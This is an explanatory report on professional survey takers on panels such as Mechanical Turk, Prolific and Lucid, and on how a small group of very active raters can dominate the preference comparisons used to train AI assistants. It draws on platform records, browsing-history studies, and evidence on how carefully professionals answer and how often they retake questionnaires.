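# Professional survey takers and the concentration of influence in AI feedback data

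## How paid survey panels and AI feedback collection work

Online survey panels are pools of people who have agreed to answer questionnaires, usually in return for money, gift cards or points. Market researchers, pollsters and academic psychologists use them because they are quick and cheap. Developers of AI assistants need people to read a model's answers and judge which ones are better, and they have often found them on the same platforms or similar ones.

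In both paid survey panels and AI feedback collection, a small number of very active people can do a large part of the work. This distorts an average noticeably only if their preferences differ from everyone else's. Evidence about how concentrated the work is therefore does not settle how much the most active people differ from the rest, or vice versa.

A professional respondent is someone who takes online surveys very often, usually for income. Researchers have no standard threshold for "very often", so a count of professionals on a panel means little unless it comes with a definition. The top share is the fraction of all the work that the most active participants do. If the busiest 10 of 200 people complete 6,000 of 10,000 tasks, the top 5% have a share of 60%.

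### Joining, finding work and getting paid

Most commercial panels are opt-in panels, meaning that people sign themselves up. Callegaro, Baker and colleagues (2014) list the usual routes in *Online panel research*: banner advertisements, advertisements next to search results for phrases such as "survey money", rewards for members who bring in friends, and hubs through which a person can join several panels at once. A new member gives a name and an email address, clicks a link in a confirmation email and fills in an enrolment questionnaire. The company keeps the answers as a profile and uses it to decide which surveys to offer.

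The organiser of a probability panel draws a random sample of addresses or telephone numbers and invites only the people in that sample, so nobody can volunteer to join. The organiser then knows each person's chance of selection, which justifies a margin of error. Nobody knows that chance for an opt-in panel, because nobody knows who saw the advertisement or how often.

Arrangements for opt-in work differ in who chooses whom. Amazon Mechanical Turk, which opened in 2005, was a marketplace where businesses and researchers, whom Amazon called requesters, posted small tasks such as surveys, transcription and data labelling, often for a few cents each. According to Amazon's *FAQs* for workers, a worker accepted a task from a list of those they qualified for, completed it and submitted it, and the site then offered another of the same kind. The requester had 30 days to approve and pay for the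 work or reject it.

Prolific, a British company that recruits research participants, controls entry more tightly. It admits people from a waiting list based on the demographic groups and expertise researchers want at the time. According to Prolific's *What is the sign-up waitlist?*, some applicants wait hours and others months. Participants see studies that match their profile, complete them on the researcher's site and get paid after the researcher approves their submission. Prolific sets minimum pay at £6 or $8 an hour.

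The polling firm YouGov also keeps a research panel, but the firm does most of the choosing of who takes which study. In the method Callegaro and colleagues described in 2014, YouGov draws a random sample from a list that represents the whole population, such as a large official survey or a voter register, and then looks for panel members who share the characteristics of each person drawn. A member who arrives after someone else has filled the place goes straight to another study. Prolific's participants pick from a live list, much as Mechanical Turk's workers did, and *Using Market-Research Panels for Behavioral Science* groups those two together as "microtask platforms", apart from the market-research panels. That grouping is probably the more useful one for understanding who ends up doing the work.

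The third arrangement is an exchange, which pools other firms' panels. In *Validating the demographic, political, psychological, and experimental results*, Coppock and McClellan (2019) tested Lucid, then the largest exchange in the United States, as a source of participants for political science experiments. Lucid, an American company, has since become part of the Swedish firm Cint. Panel companies sent their members to Lucid, which asked for their age, gender, income and other basic details, then sent each person to a buyer who wanted people of that description. About 375,000 different people came through each day, and in 2018 a buyer could expect to pay around $1 for each completed ten-minute survey. The exchange leaves rewards to the panel companies that supply it. According to Cint's *Sample sourcing FAQ*, most suppliers give points or gift cards, some pay cash and some give nothing.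 Cint counted more than 200 million completed surveys in 2024, from over 800 suppliers. One person can belong to several of those panels and reach the same survey twice, so sellers of pooled samples have to search for duplicates.

### Why a few people can do much of the work

Paying per task does not limit how much one person can contribute. At Prolific's minimum of $8 an hour, someone who takes part for two hours a month earns $16. Someone who could find 160 hours of studies a month would earn $1,280 and do as much work as 80 such participants. Prolific tells participants that the site is "not intended to be a full-time job", but some people did work full-time on Mechanical Turk. In *Mechanical Turk is Closing*, Kauffman (2026), a former full-time worker, describes turning to the site in 2015, when illness made it necessary to work from home, and later becoming an organiser among its workers.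 Kauffman writes that many others depended on the site in the same way.

First-come access adds to this by favoring people who spend the most time watching for studies. Those who check once a week will mostly find places that regular users haven't taken. Prolific's *How are studies distributed* says that studies without special entry criteria go to whoever starts first. Prolific's *Why am I not seeing studies or study places available?* says that places can disappear after a participant sees a study but before they click on it, and the company recommends a browser extension that gives instant alerts.

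A worker's record could also give them access to more tasks. Academic requesters on Mechanical Turk commonly admitted only workers with an approval rate of at least 95% and 100 or more completed tasks. Amazon gave its best performers a "Masters" status, which let them take tasks closed to other workers. Workers could not apply for this status; Amazon chose them using statistical models based on approval rates, time on the marketplace and variety of work.

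Casual members of conventional panels tend to drop out. Callegaro and colleagues note that people seldom resign from a panel and far more often simply stop answering. Some companies remove inactive members, which raises the response rate to each survey but leaves a more active group whose answers may differ from those of the people removed. Cint advises clients to assume that only about 5% of email invitations bring anyone to a survey.

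Several rules limit how much frequent participants can contribute. Amazon limited the number of tasks a worker could do in a day, mainly to stop automated scripts. Prolific may temporarily send fewer invitations to people who have completed many studies recently. Demographic quotas help a little, because once a survey has enough young men, no more can join, however quickly they respond. But frequent respondents can still fill each age or sex category.

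How much one person can influence a result depends on the kind of job. A survey normally takes one response from each person, so a professional respondent gains influence by taking many surveys. A labelling job has no such limit unless the requester sets one. If a job has 5,000 items that need one answer each, a fast worker who stays with the batch can supply hundreds of those answers.

Frequent survey takers can have a much larger share of the answers in a labelling task, where each person can label many items, than in a survey that each person answers once. Coppock and McClellan surveyed 3,504 Lucid respondents in March 2016, who reported taking an average of 4.28 surveys a month. The 98% who took fewer than one a day averaged 2.43. The remaining 2% therefore averaged roughly 95 a month and took about 44% of all the surveys the sample reported, but they supplied only 2% of the answers in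 Coppock and McClellan's own survey. If the whole sample had labelled a batch of items at the same relative pace, that 2% would have produced nearly half of the labels. These figures rely on people's own estimates of their habits, and a handful of exaggerated replies could account for much of the 44%, but the contrast would remain even if the true share were smaller.

### From a rater's choice to a trained assistant

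Collecting AI feedback resembles the labelling job. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model to produce responses that people prefer. It starts with a language model that can already write fluently and follow simple instructions, and it has three steps.

In the first, the developer has the model write two responses to a prompt. A rater, meaning a person who judges AI outputs for training or evaluation, reads both and picks the better one. Each judgement is one comparison. Developers tend to prefer comparisons to marks out of ten because one rater's seven may be another's five.

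In the second step the developer uses the comparisons to fit a reward model. This is usually another language model, which the developer has altered so that it reads a prompt and a response and returns a single number, the reward. The link between these numbers and the raters' choices is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, long before anyone had this use for it. If r_A and r_B are the rewards of responses A and B, then

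P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))).

Suppose a user asks how to get red wine out of a shirt, and the reward model gives response A a reward of 2 and response B a reward of 1. The difference is 1, so the formula puts the chance that a rater prefers A at 1/(1 + exp(−1)), or about 73%. Rewards of 12 and 11 would also give 73%, because the formula uses only the difference. Equal rewards would give 50%, and a difference of 3 would give about 95%.

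The reward model's first numbers are close to arbitrary, and training corrects them. For each comparison the training program works out what probability the formula gave to the choice that the rater in fact made, and takes the negative logarithm of it. This quantity is the loss. In the example it is 0.31 if the rater chose A, and 1.31 if the rater chose B, the less expected answer. The program then adjusts the reward model, over and over, so as to lower the average loss across the whole dataset:

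loss = −(1/N) × the sum, over all N comparisons, of log P(chosen response preferred to rejected response).

N is the number of comparisons. The standard loss includes neither the number of raters nor a label for who made each choice. A rater who made 2,000 comparisons contributes 2,000 terms to the sum, and so has a hundred times the weight of a rater who made 20. A developer who kept a record of which rater made each comparison could give every rater the same total weight by dividing each term by the number of comparisons its rater made.

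In the third step, which doesn't involve the raters, the assistant writes responses to many new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the assistant so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the original model, because the reward model's scores become unreliable on text unlike anything the raters saw. The reward model can score far more responses than the raters ever read, so the preferences of a few busy raters may shape answers to questions that none of them considered. A popular shortcut, direct preference optimisation, skips the separate reward model and fits the assistant directly to the comparisons, using the same formula, again with one term for each comparison. Developers also train on judgements from other AI models and on tasks that a computer can check, so human comparisons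 are one of several influences on the finished assistant.

### Where the two meet

Amazon advertised Mechanical Turk as a way to build and evaluate machine learning systems as well as a place to run surveys. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, recruited raters there for comparison data that it released in 2022. Prolific now tells participants that AI-related tasks will appear on their dashboard alongside ordinary studies when their profile fits. A person can therefore use one account to fill in psychology questionnaires and judge chatbot answers, but this does not show that the people who take the most surveys also do the most rating. Developers also hire many raters through specialist data-labelling firms, which have their own methods of selection, training and pay, so findings about survey panels may not apply to those raters.

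Mechanical Turk shut permanently on 30 September 2026, according to Amazon's *FAQs* (2026). Amazon had stopped accepting new customers on 30 July, and news of the closure broke on 25 August. Developers also lost the option of sending labelling and review jobs to Mechanical Turk's workers through two other Amazon products. In *Amazon Mechanical Turk to Shut Down Sept. 30 After 21 Years*, Abdullahi (2026) reports that Amazon gave no specific reason for the closure, and notes that AI systems had begun to take over some of the simple data tasks that people once did on the site.

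Research on Mechanical Turk's workers, including how unevenly they shared the tasks, describes a marketplace that no longer exists. Its figures may not apply to Prolific or Cint, where people find work under different rules, but they are still relevant to public datasets that contain comparisons made by Mechanical Turk raters.

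## Platform records of how unevenly the work is shared

Sites that pay people per task have to log who completed what. Those logs are the most direct evidence of how unevenly people share the work, because they do not rely on workers' memory of their own habits. Outsiders seldom see a whole log, but researchers who ran studies on Mechanical Turk could download the worker IDs from their own tasks and pool them with their colleagues'. Firms that sell access to participants have also published a few figures about their own sites.

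### Repeat participants on Mechanical Turk

In 2014 a group of psychologists published an early count based on pooled records from 132 academic studies that they and their collaborators had run. The records covered 16,408 completed tasks by 7,498 workers. The busiest 10% of workers did 41% of the tasks, and the busiest 1% did 11%. The top 10% therefore averaged about nine tasks each, while the other workers averaged between one and two.

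Some of that unevenness is luck. Workers averaged just over two tasks each, so a few would happen to do four or five even if all were equally keen. Under a simple chance model, the top tenth would do about 21% of the tasks, and the observed 41% is about twice that. By default, Mechanical Turk let a worker take each study only once, which limited how far ahead the busiest could get. When the psychologists surveyed 300 workers about their habits, the top tenth from the pooled records made up a quarter of the respondents. They did not report spending more time on the site than the others, however, so they may have been better at finding academic studies.

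Stewart, Ungemach and colleagues (2015), in *The average laboratory samples a population of 7,300 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers*, pooled a much larger set of records, covering 114,460 completed sessions by 33,408 workers for seven laboratories in the United States, Europe and Australia between January 2012 and March 2015. Of those workers, 36% had taken part in studies for more than one laboratory. To estimate how many different people a laboratory could reach, the researchers used capture–recapture, a method from ecology.

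The method works like this. A murky tank holds an unknown number of fish. Someone catches five, tags them and puts them back, and the next day catches four, one of which has a tag. A quarter of the second catch has tags, so the five tagged fish are probably about a quarter of all the fish, and the tank holds about 20. In general,

N = n₁ × n₂ / m,

where n₁ is the size of the first catch, n₂ the size of the second, and m the number of individuals in both. Stewart and colleagues applied the same logic to two large surveys that ran side by side on Mechanical Turk in the spring of 2015. One drew 9,950 workers and the other 3,014, with 1,839 people taking both. The formula gives 9,950 × 3,014 / 1,839, or about 16,300 workers.

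The estimates for the seven laboratories came from a more elaborate version of the method, which allows for people joining and leaving. An average laboratory could reach an estimated 7,300 or so workers in any three months, and all seven together could reach about 11,800. Amazon was advertising 500,000 workers at the time. Roughly a quarter of the workers left every three months, and newcomers replaced them.

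Higher pay did not enlarge the pool of workers. The best-paid quarter of the tasks reached an estimated 6,200 people, and the worst-paid quarter 8,400. Larger batches reached more people, from an estimated 3,400 for the smallest to 11,400 for the largest. Both results fit the researchers' suggestion that very active workers find tasks quickly and crowd out the rest. Each worker can take a survey only once, so a large survey still has places for others after the most active workers have taken it.

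### The less active majority

The capture–recapture formula assumes that every worker is equally likely to appear in a sample. If some are more likely to appear than others, the overlap between the two samples consists mostly of regulars and is too large, so the estimate is too low. In a pool of 1,000 workers, for example, 100 regulars might have a 50% chance of appearing in a given month and the other 900 a 5% chance. Each month's sample would contain about 95 people, and about 27 would appear in both months, 25 of them regulars. The formula would then give about 330 workers, a third of the true number.

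Difallah, Filatova and Ipeirotis (2018), in *Demographics and Dynamics of Mechanical Turk Workers*, argue that this is why the figure of 7,300 is wrong. They posted a 30-second survey on the site every 15 minutes from March 2015 to July 2017, paid five cents per response, and let each worker answer once every 30 days. They received 84,511 responses from 39,461 workers. Applied to April and June 2015, the simple formula gives a total workforce of about 13,400. That cannot be right, because nearly three times as many people answered over the 28 months, and turnover alone does not explain how often they answered. Far more workers took part just once than equal activity would predict, and more than expected came back repeatedly.

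They therefore fitted a curve that lets the chance of taking part differ from person to person, and used it to estimate how many workers had never answered. They estimated that this group made up 78% of all workers, so the 39,461 who did answer were 22% of a total of about 178,800. Only about 2,450 of them would be available at any moment. The total depends heavily on the shape of the curve. It also includes everyone who was on the site at any time in those 28 months, even though half the workers left within about 13 months. A more cautious method gave a minimum of about 97,600.

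To account for frequent participants, Stewart and colleagues reran their analysis without the workers who appeared in ten or more of the 13 quarters. The joint estimate for the seven laboratories rose only from 11,800 to 12,400. Difallah and colleagues reply that removing the most frequent participants does not help, because those who remain still differ widely. Difallah and colleagues are probably right about the size of the workforce, and Stewart and colleagues' lower figure is better read as a rough count of the people who kept taking part in a laboratory's studies.

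Direct counts soon showed that the workforce was large. *Tapped out or barely tapped?* (Robinson, Rosenzweig and colleagues, 2019) drew on the records of TurkPrime, a company whose software let researchers run studies on Mechanical Turk. At least 250,810 workers had completed a task through the software. About 80,000 to 85,000 American workers were active each year from 2016 to 2018, and more than half of each year's workers were new.

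The same records show that a small share of workers did much of the work. Robinson and colleagues grouped workers by how many tasks they had ever completed on Mechanical Turk. The 72.4% who had completed fewer than 1,000 tasks did 12.3% of the work that went through TurkPrime. The most experienced 5.7% did 42.2%, about 44 times as much per person as the less experienced group. In a typical year, the most experienced group had fewer than 5,000 people.

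These percentages are approximate because TurkPrime did not have workers' full histories, so the researchers inferred each worker's experience from the strictest entry requirement the worker had ever met. Someone who had done 6,000 tasks but had never entered a study that required 5,000 would be placed in a lower group. The 5.7% are also the workers with the longest records, who may not be exactly the ones who did the most TurkPrime tasks. Ranking workers by TurkPrime tasks alone would have given the top 5.7% a share of at least 42.2%.

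The paper's researchers have ties to TurkPrime, which sells recruitment services, so the company had a commercial interest in showing that Mechanical Turk had plenty of fresh participants and that researchers needed better tools to reach them. This is a reason to treat the paper's advice with caution, but the count of 250,810 is a simple tally, and the concentration is consistent with the pooled academic records.

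Robinson and colleagues attribute the concentration of work among so few people mainly to entry requirements. Close to 35% of workers had completed fewer than 100 tasks, so the usual requirement of at least 100 excluded them. But when the researchers opened one study to everybody and asked for 250 people, only seven of those who took part had completed fewer than 100 tasks, and about 63% had completed 5,000 or more. Removing the requirements hardly changed who took part, which suggests that speed and time spent on the site were enough to keep newcomers out.

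Capping workers' experience did change it. The researchers ran another study at the same time for workers with fewer than 50 completed tasks, and it filled in about a day, as the open one did. In a later test, they reserved a study for 100 randomly chosen little-used workers, and 48 completed it. They recommend quotas, such as reserving 70% of places for workers with fewer than 1,000 completed tasks. *The Superworker Sampling Bias on Mechanical Turk*, by Moss and Litman of the same team, adds that the busiest workers use scripts to find tasks and take up more of a study's places as its pay rises.

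### Prolific's own figures

Prolific published figures on its participants' activity from December 2019. In one week, the most active 5% of participants supplied 20% of the responses. Among people who had completed at least one study in the previous 90 days, half had submitted 44 or more responses in total. The company presented both figures as signs of a problem it was working on, because familiarity with common study tasks can change how people answer.

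Prolific also compared itself with Mechanical Turk, where it said the top 5% completed 40% of the tasks. The figure appears to come from the TurkPrime records, which Moss and Litman round to "about 40%". Prolific was competing with Mechanical Turk for the same customers, and its comparison used one week of activity for one platform and several years for the other.

*What over 1,000,000 participants tell us about online research protocols* (Tomczak, Gordon and colleagues, 2023) is the largest published analysis of Prolific's records. It covers 152,127 studies that ran on Prolific in 2022, along with records of a million participants from Gorilla, a British company that sells software for building and hosting online experiments. Everyone who wrote it worked for one of the two firms. It reports how many people a typical Prolific study recruited (a median of 50), how long studies took and which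 filters researchers chose. It does not report how many studies each person completed, so it cannot show what share of the work the busiest participants did.

Prolific's more recent figures have the same gap. *Prolific in 2025* (Sinha, 2025) reports that participants spent more than 8 million hours that year on over 380,000 studies and tasks, including evaluations of AI models. Bradley (2026), Prolific's chief executive, puts the membership at more than 200,000. Together, these figures imply roughly 40 hours per member per year. The busiest 5% would have averaged about three hours a week each if they did a fifth of the hours, or about six if they did two-fifths. Prolific's records could show which is closer, but the only figure it has published for the share of work done by its busiest members is from 2019.

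### Why a week and a year give different shares

The share of tasks done by the most active people depends on the length of the period measured, even when nobody's behaviour changes. Suppose that 100 people use a site each week. Ten are regulars who do five tasks a week. The other 90 do one task each, then leave, and 90 new people replace them. In any week, the top 5% are five of the regulars, who do 25 of the 140 tasks, or 18%.

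Over 50 weeks, the same site has had 4,510 different users, so the top 5% is 226 people: all ten regulars and 216 casual users. They did 2,716 of the 7,000 tasks, or 39%. The longer period adds thousands of people who barely took part, which makes the top 5% large enough to include every regular. The difference between 18% and 39% is about as large as that between Prolific's 20% and Mechanical Turk's 40%. Mechanical Turk may still have been the more concentrated of the two, but those figures are not enough to establish that.

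A longer period can also lower the share. If different people are busy in different weeks, perhaps because they do many surveys for a week when money is short and then stop, each week has its own heavy users but the work looks more evenly shared over the year. The day of the week also matters, since Tomczak and colleagues found 30,000 to 40,000 fewer people active on Prolific on a weekend day than in midweek. A Saturday count would therefore cover a different group of people than a Wednesday count.

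Lifetime totals are also misleading because they combine how often people take part with how long they have been members. Someone who takes one study a month reaches 44 in less than four years, while someone who takes two a day gets there in about three weeks. Prolific's median also leaves out everyone who had been inactive for 90 days, many of whom presumably tried a few studies and left. The median for everyone who ever joined would probably be much lower.

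### One person, several accounts

Every figure so far comes from the records of one site or one group of laboratories, and treats each account as a person. Someone who completes 40 surveys a week, ten on each of four panels, appears in each panel's records as a moderately active member. The busiest people are the most likely to spread their work across panels, so each panel's records understate how much they do. Pooling the records without matching identities would still count this person as four moderately active members.

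The polling firm Morning Consult found that some people reached its surveys through more than one source. *Collecting Unique, High-Quality Respondents in Today's Online Sample Marketplace* (2023), by two of the firm's researchers, describes using "fingerprinting" to recognise returning people from their cookies and device characteristics. The researchers looked at more than 300,000 American responses from the second half of 2022, all from people who had answered more than once. Of the repeat respondents who came through one panel, 40% had previously arrived from a different source. At another panel, fewer than 5% of responses came from people who consistently used that panel.

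Some of these people had joined several panels, while others had joined only one, which had sold their responses through another without their knowledge. In a week-long test, Morning Consult asked an exchange to block anyone who had already taken part. One respondent still completed the survey four times, through four panels that had each assigned them a different identifier. The four sets of demographic answers matched, which supports the firm's view that this was one person. Morning Consult sells polling and promotes its fingerprinting as a reason to choose it, but its findings concern a weakness in the panel responses it buys.

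### Rules that spread the work or concentrate it

A platform can change the share of work done by its most active participants by changing who sees a study first. In 2019 Prolific did this mainly through "adaptive rate limiting". When many participants were active and places were scarce, it gave priority to people who had spent less time on studies recently. When studies were filling slowly, it relaxed the limit and let frequent participants take more. Prolific acknowledged that a stricter limit spreads the work further but slows data collection. The 20% figure therefore partly reflects that week's settings and how much work was available.

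Researchers can also set their own limits on participants' experience. Damer (2016) announced a Prolific filter that sets a minimum or maximum number of previous submissions. Tomczak and colleagues found that 11% of studies used it in 2022, but they do not report how many used it to bring in newcomers rather than exclude them. A quarter of studies filtered on approval rate.

Prolific's *Which participants will take my study?* reports that by November 2025 the company had switched off a feature that balanced experienced participants against newer ones. Its June 2026 guidance, *How do I choose who takes my study?*, no longer mentions the feature and warns that the system may put speed first when a researcher's filters leave few eligible people. AI work often calls for specialists, and Sinha counts just over 11,000 participants with proven skills in AI annotation, about one in 20 of the membership.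 If a job is open only to them and the system favours speed, the fastest of a small group could do a large part of it.

Limits on entry have less obvious effects. Charalambides (2021) announced the waiting list as a way to ensure that existing members could take part in a meaningful number of studies. Keeping the membership small gives each person more work, but it also keeps out casual users, which makes the remaining members look more equal. Prolific also lets some people join with "limited access", who see only a select number of studies. This has the opposite effect, because these members cannot do much work even if they want to.

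In July 2026 Prolific was rebuilding the system that distributes studies. According to Prolific's *Known issue (July 2026)* (2026), studies were filling faster than usual, and participants more often found them full. With first-come access, that may have temporarily given the most active participants a larger share of places. Prolific gave no end date for the work and no figures on who was getting the places.

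## Browsing records of frequent survey takers

A browser's history, unlike a platform's log, can show all the survey taking of someone who belongs to several panels. *Survey Professionalism* (Clemm von Hohenberg, Ventura and colleagues, 2025) uses histories shared by 3,886 American survey takers to estimate how common heavy survey taking is and to check whether the heaviest survey takers gave different or worse answers.

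### Collecting and sorting the visits

The survey takers came from three sources. In 2018, Facebook advertisements brought in 707 people, who were paid for the survey and could win one of five $100 gift cards if they uploaded their browsing history. In 2019, Lucid, the exchange that pools other firms' panels, supplied 2,222 people, who received up to $25 for their histories. The remaining 957, surveyed in 2018, were YouGov members who had already agreed to let the firm track their browsing. The researchers dropped anyone with less than a week of records, which left more than 96 million visits.

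Facebook and Lucid participants submitted their stored desktop browser history, which went back up to 90 days. YouGov's software recorded visits as they happened for about two months, on phones as well as computers.

Each record of a visit contains a person, a web address and a time. The researchers identified survey sites from the part of the address that names the site. They started with a published list of questionnaire software, such as Qualtrics and SurveyMonkey, and added every site with "survey" in its name. Research assistants then went through the 500 most visited sites in each sample and marked those where people find questionnaires, answer them or collect rewards. When two assistants judged the same sites, they agreed on 88% to 94% of them.

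"Survey visits" include visits to sign up, look through offers and cash in points. One questionnaire can also produce many visits, so 100 survey visits represent far fewer than 100 surveys. The most visited survey sites included Mechanical Turk and the rewards site Swagbucks. Some of what the researchers counted as survey taking was probably other paid work, including the labelling tasks that Mechanical Turk also offered.

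The obvious alternative to browsing records is to ask people how many surveys they take, as most earlier studies did. But respondents may give a low number if they suspect that researchers don't want professionals, and even honest ones would struggle to remember. In *How Well Do People Report Time Spent on Facebook*, Ernala, Burke and colleagues describe how people also find it hard to answer questions about social media accurately. The answer options can also make the heaviest survey takers impossible to pick out. In SDAResources' *profresp*, a public dataset from a 2020 study of professional respondents, the top answer to a question about how many internet surveys someone has ever completed is "more than 30", so a person who has done 31 would give the same answer as a person who has done 3,000.

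### How common the professionals were

The researchers mainly define a professional as someone who makes more than 100 survey visits per active day (a day when the person was online). In two alternative definitions, a professional is someone who makes more than half of their visits to survey sites, or someone who spends more than half of their browsing time on them.

| | Facebook ads | Lucid | YouGov |
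|---|---|---|---|
| Survey sites' share of all visits | 10.2% | 54.6% | 23.9% |
| Survey sites' share of browsing time | 8.7% | 43.0% | 18.2% |
| People with over 100 survey visits per active day | 1.7% | 34.7% | 7.6% |
| People who meet any of the three definitions | 11.9% | 71.4% | 16.6% |

The Lucid sample made about nine visits to survey sites for every visit to Google. In the Facebook sample, Google got more than twice as many visits as all the survey sites together. (A preprint that Clemm von Hohenberg and colleagues posted in August 2024 has slightly different figures for professionals, 34.3% on Lucid and 7.9% on YouGov. The erratum that followed the journal version of Clemm von Hohenberg and colleagues corrects only an email address.)

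Lucid ranks far above the other two samples on every measure, but the order of Facebook and YouGov is less certain. YouGov's tracker recorded fewer visits of every kind, at about 110 per person per day if each record covered the full two months, compared with about 370 on Lucid. A threshold of 100 survey visits a day is therefore harder to reach in the YouGov data. Under the most generous single definition, the shares of professionals were nearly equal, at 10.9% of the Facebook sample and 11.6% of the YouGov sample.

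The first row gives percentages of all the visits in a sample, so people who browse more count for more. When the researchers instead averaged each person's percentage, YouGov's figure fell from 23.9% to 16.3%, Lucid's from 54.6% to 49.7%, and Facebook's from 10.2% to 8.4%. The heaviest survey takers evidently made more visits overall than other people, which gave their habits extra weight in the pooled figures. A dataset of AI feedback that counts every comparison equally likewise gives extra weight to the people who contribute the most comparisons.

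The Facebook sample had the fewest professionals by the main definition, but its survey visits were the most concentrated, with a few people accounting for most of them. Visits were least concentrated in the Lucid sample. Prevalence and concentration can differ in this way because they measure different things. If every member of a panel did surveys for eight hours a day, all of them would be professionals, but the top 5% would do only 5% of the work. If one member in a hundred did so and the others took a survey once a month, the panel would have very few professionals, but the top 5% would do most of the work. A buyer therefore can't use the percentage of professionals to judge whether a few people will dominate a labelling job, and could be misled by trying.

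### Who agreed to share their history

People who take surveys for money may be more willing than others to share their browsing history for pay. Of the 15,589 people who began the survey on Lucid, 2,462 (15.8%) donated their records, compared with 29.5% on Facebook. Nobody outside YouGov knows how many members the firm approached to build its tracked panel.

The researchers knew the age, gender, education and ethnicity of both donors and non-donors, and for Lucid and YouGov their politics too. They weighted the donors to match the two groups combined on these characteristics. This solves the problem only if professionals are as common among non-donors as among donors with the same characteristics. A check on YouGov, the only sample where the researchers could do it, supports that assumption. Professionals should be less likely to drop out of a survey with several parts, so if donors included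 more professionals, donors would drop out less often than non-donors. The two groups dropped out at about the same rate.

They also recalculated the results assuming that professionals were less common among non-donors. Lucid's share fell from 34.7% to about 20%, YouGov's from 7.6% to just under 5%, and Facebook's from 1.7% to 1.1%. Judging by the numbers of donors and non-donors, they assumed that non-donors were half as likely as donors to be professionals. Half is a reasonable guess, but the true figure could be lower. If none of Lucid's non-donors were professionals, its share would be about 5.5%. That seems very unlikely, given how many surveys pass through an exchange, but it can't be ruled out from the data.

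### Whether professionals differed from other people

On Lucid, professionals were older, better educated and more often white than other respondents, but of these differences only age held under every definition of a professional. They were also more conservative, under every definition, and more interested in politics. On YouGov, professionals knew less about politics and followed it less, which is roughly the opposite of the Lucid result. They also felt warmer towards the party they opposed, under every definition.

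Clemm von Hohenberg and colleagues conclude that there are no consistent demographic or political differences. This is accurate for the three samples together, but part of the inconsistency may come from how few professionals two of the samples had. By the main definition, there were about 12 professionals in the Facebook sample (1.7%), about 73 in the YouGov sample (7.6%), and about 770 in the Lucid sample (34.7%).

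A small group can reveal only large differences. Researchers usually measure the gap between two groups in standard deviations, which describe how widely individuals vary. Ignoring the weights, a gap would have to be about 0.57 standard deviations in the Facebook sample to be statistically significant by the usual test, compared with about 0.24 on YouGov and 0.09 on Lucid. For men's height, those gaps would be roughly 4 centimetres, 1.7 centimetres and 6 millimetres. The Facebook sample could easily have missed a moderate difference in ideology, so the lack of a detected difference there is weak evidence that none exists. Lucid is the best test of the three, and professionals there were reliably older and more conservative.

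This matters less for a survey than for a labelling job. Suppose professionals are 7.6% of a sample and choose some answer 10 percentage points more often than everyone else. If each person takes the survey once, professionals raise the overall result by less than one point. If they supplied half the judgements in a labelling job, they would raise it by five points. So the researchers can be right that professionals "do not, by and large, distort inferences" from surveys, and the same people could still shift a dataset in which they supply a much larger share of the judgements.

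The comparison also covers a narrow range of views. It includes party, ideology, feelings about the other party, and political interest and knowledge. Two groups could match on all of these and still disagree about how long a chatbot's answer should be or how bluntly it should correct a mistake.

### Whether they answered less carefully

The median professional took 6.9% less time than the median non-professional on Lucid (1 minute 26 seconds less on a survey of about 21 minutes), 13.4% less on Facebook and 18.7% less on YouGov. Professionals were also more likely to finish in well under the typical time, though this difference was not always statistically significant. Speed alone doesn't show carelessness, since someone who has filled in hundreds of rating scales can finish the next one quickly without skipping anything.

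Straightlining, or choosing the same scale point for every item in a grid, is a clearer sign of inattention when some of the items are worded in reverse. Someone who strongly agrees both that abortion should be legal and that it should be banned has probably not read the questions. The researchers looked for straightlining in sets of questions about gun control, hostility between the parties and abortion. They did not count people who chose the midpoint throughout, because someone with no opinion might honestly do that. Professionals straightlined somewhat more in all three samples, but the difference was statistically significant only in YouGov's sample, and it lost significance under the other definitions of a professional.

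The most thorough test compared people's answers across waves, since each survey had more than one wave and repeated many of the same questions. Someone who clicks at random both times will give two answers that have little to do with each other. For each question, the researchers predicted a person's second answer from the first and measured how far the real answers scattered around the prediction, allowing the scatter to differ between professionals and other respondents. If professionals were paying less attention, their answers should scatter more.

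On average, professional survey takers were no less consistent than other respondents when they answered the same question twice. The two groups differed significantly in consistency on 13 of 59 questions in the Facebook sample, 19 of 149 on Lucid and 6 of 31 on YouGov. That is more than the one in 20 that chance would produce if the questions were independent, but professionals were more consistent on some questions and less consistent on others, and the differences roughly cancelled out. A simpler analysis of the size of the change between the two answers also found no sign that professionals changed more.

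This is good evidence against random clicking but weaker evidence against other bad habits, because a person who always picks the second option from the left will also look stable. The test also leaves out anyone who did not come back for the later wave. The Lucid survey also included two experiments, and the treatments had similar effects on professionals and non-professionals. People who had stopped reading would presumably have reacted less. Together, the results suggest that most professionals read the questions about as carefully as everyone else and finish them faster.

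### Repeated attempts at the same questionnaire

The least reassuring results concern people who return to the same questionnaire. Many survey platforms give each questionnaire its own permanent address, so return visits show up in the browsing history. The researchers worked out the address patterns of 11 platforms and found that participants had visited 70,220 different questionnaires a total of 273,840 times. To avoid counting accidental double clicks, they ignored any return made within an hour or without visiting another site in between.

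By this measure, 71.5% of the Lucid sample tried to take at least one questionnaire more than once, compared with 26.7% of the Facebook sample and 15.3% of the YouGov sample. The average Lucid participant tried to take 8.3 questionnaires more than once. With a minimum gap of 24 hours instead of one hour, the share of the Lucid sample was still 68.2%.

Repeated attempts were much more common among professionals. On Lucid, 85.1% of them had at least one, compared with 44.6% of the others. The figures were 74.4% and 21.1% on Facebook, and 69.2% and 8.2% on YouGov. For this comparison, the researchers defined a professional as someone who spent more than half of their browsing time on survey sites. This definition is loose for Lucid. The overall rate of 71.5% there implies that about two-thirds of the sample counted as professionals, compared with about a third under the 100-visit rule.

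Some of the gap arises because professionals open more questionnaires and so have more chances to repeat one. If each questionnaire had a 5% chance of leading to a repeated attempt, whoever opened it, someone who opened 10 would have a 40% chance of at least one repeat, and someone who opened 40 would have an 87% chance. Those figures are close to Lucid's, even though the example assumes no difference in honesty. However, professionals also repeated a larger share of the questionnaires they opened, so opportunity doesn't explain the whole gap.

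A repeated attempt may not have led to a second completed survey, because the platform may have turned the person away. It may also have been honest. A panel may have sent the person to a survey they had already taken through another panel, or a study that collects daily reports may have used one link throughout. The researchers considered whether people were taking long breaks, but few spent as much as an hour on one question. Repeated attempts were somewhat more common among Republicans, people over 65 and people who were not white. Survey companies find some of these groups hard to recruit, and may send the same members the same invitation too often. YouGov's own questionnaires run on a closed system that was not among the 11 platforms, so the 15.3% describes what its members did elsewhere.

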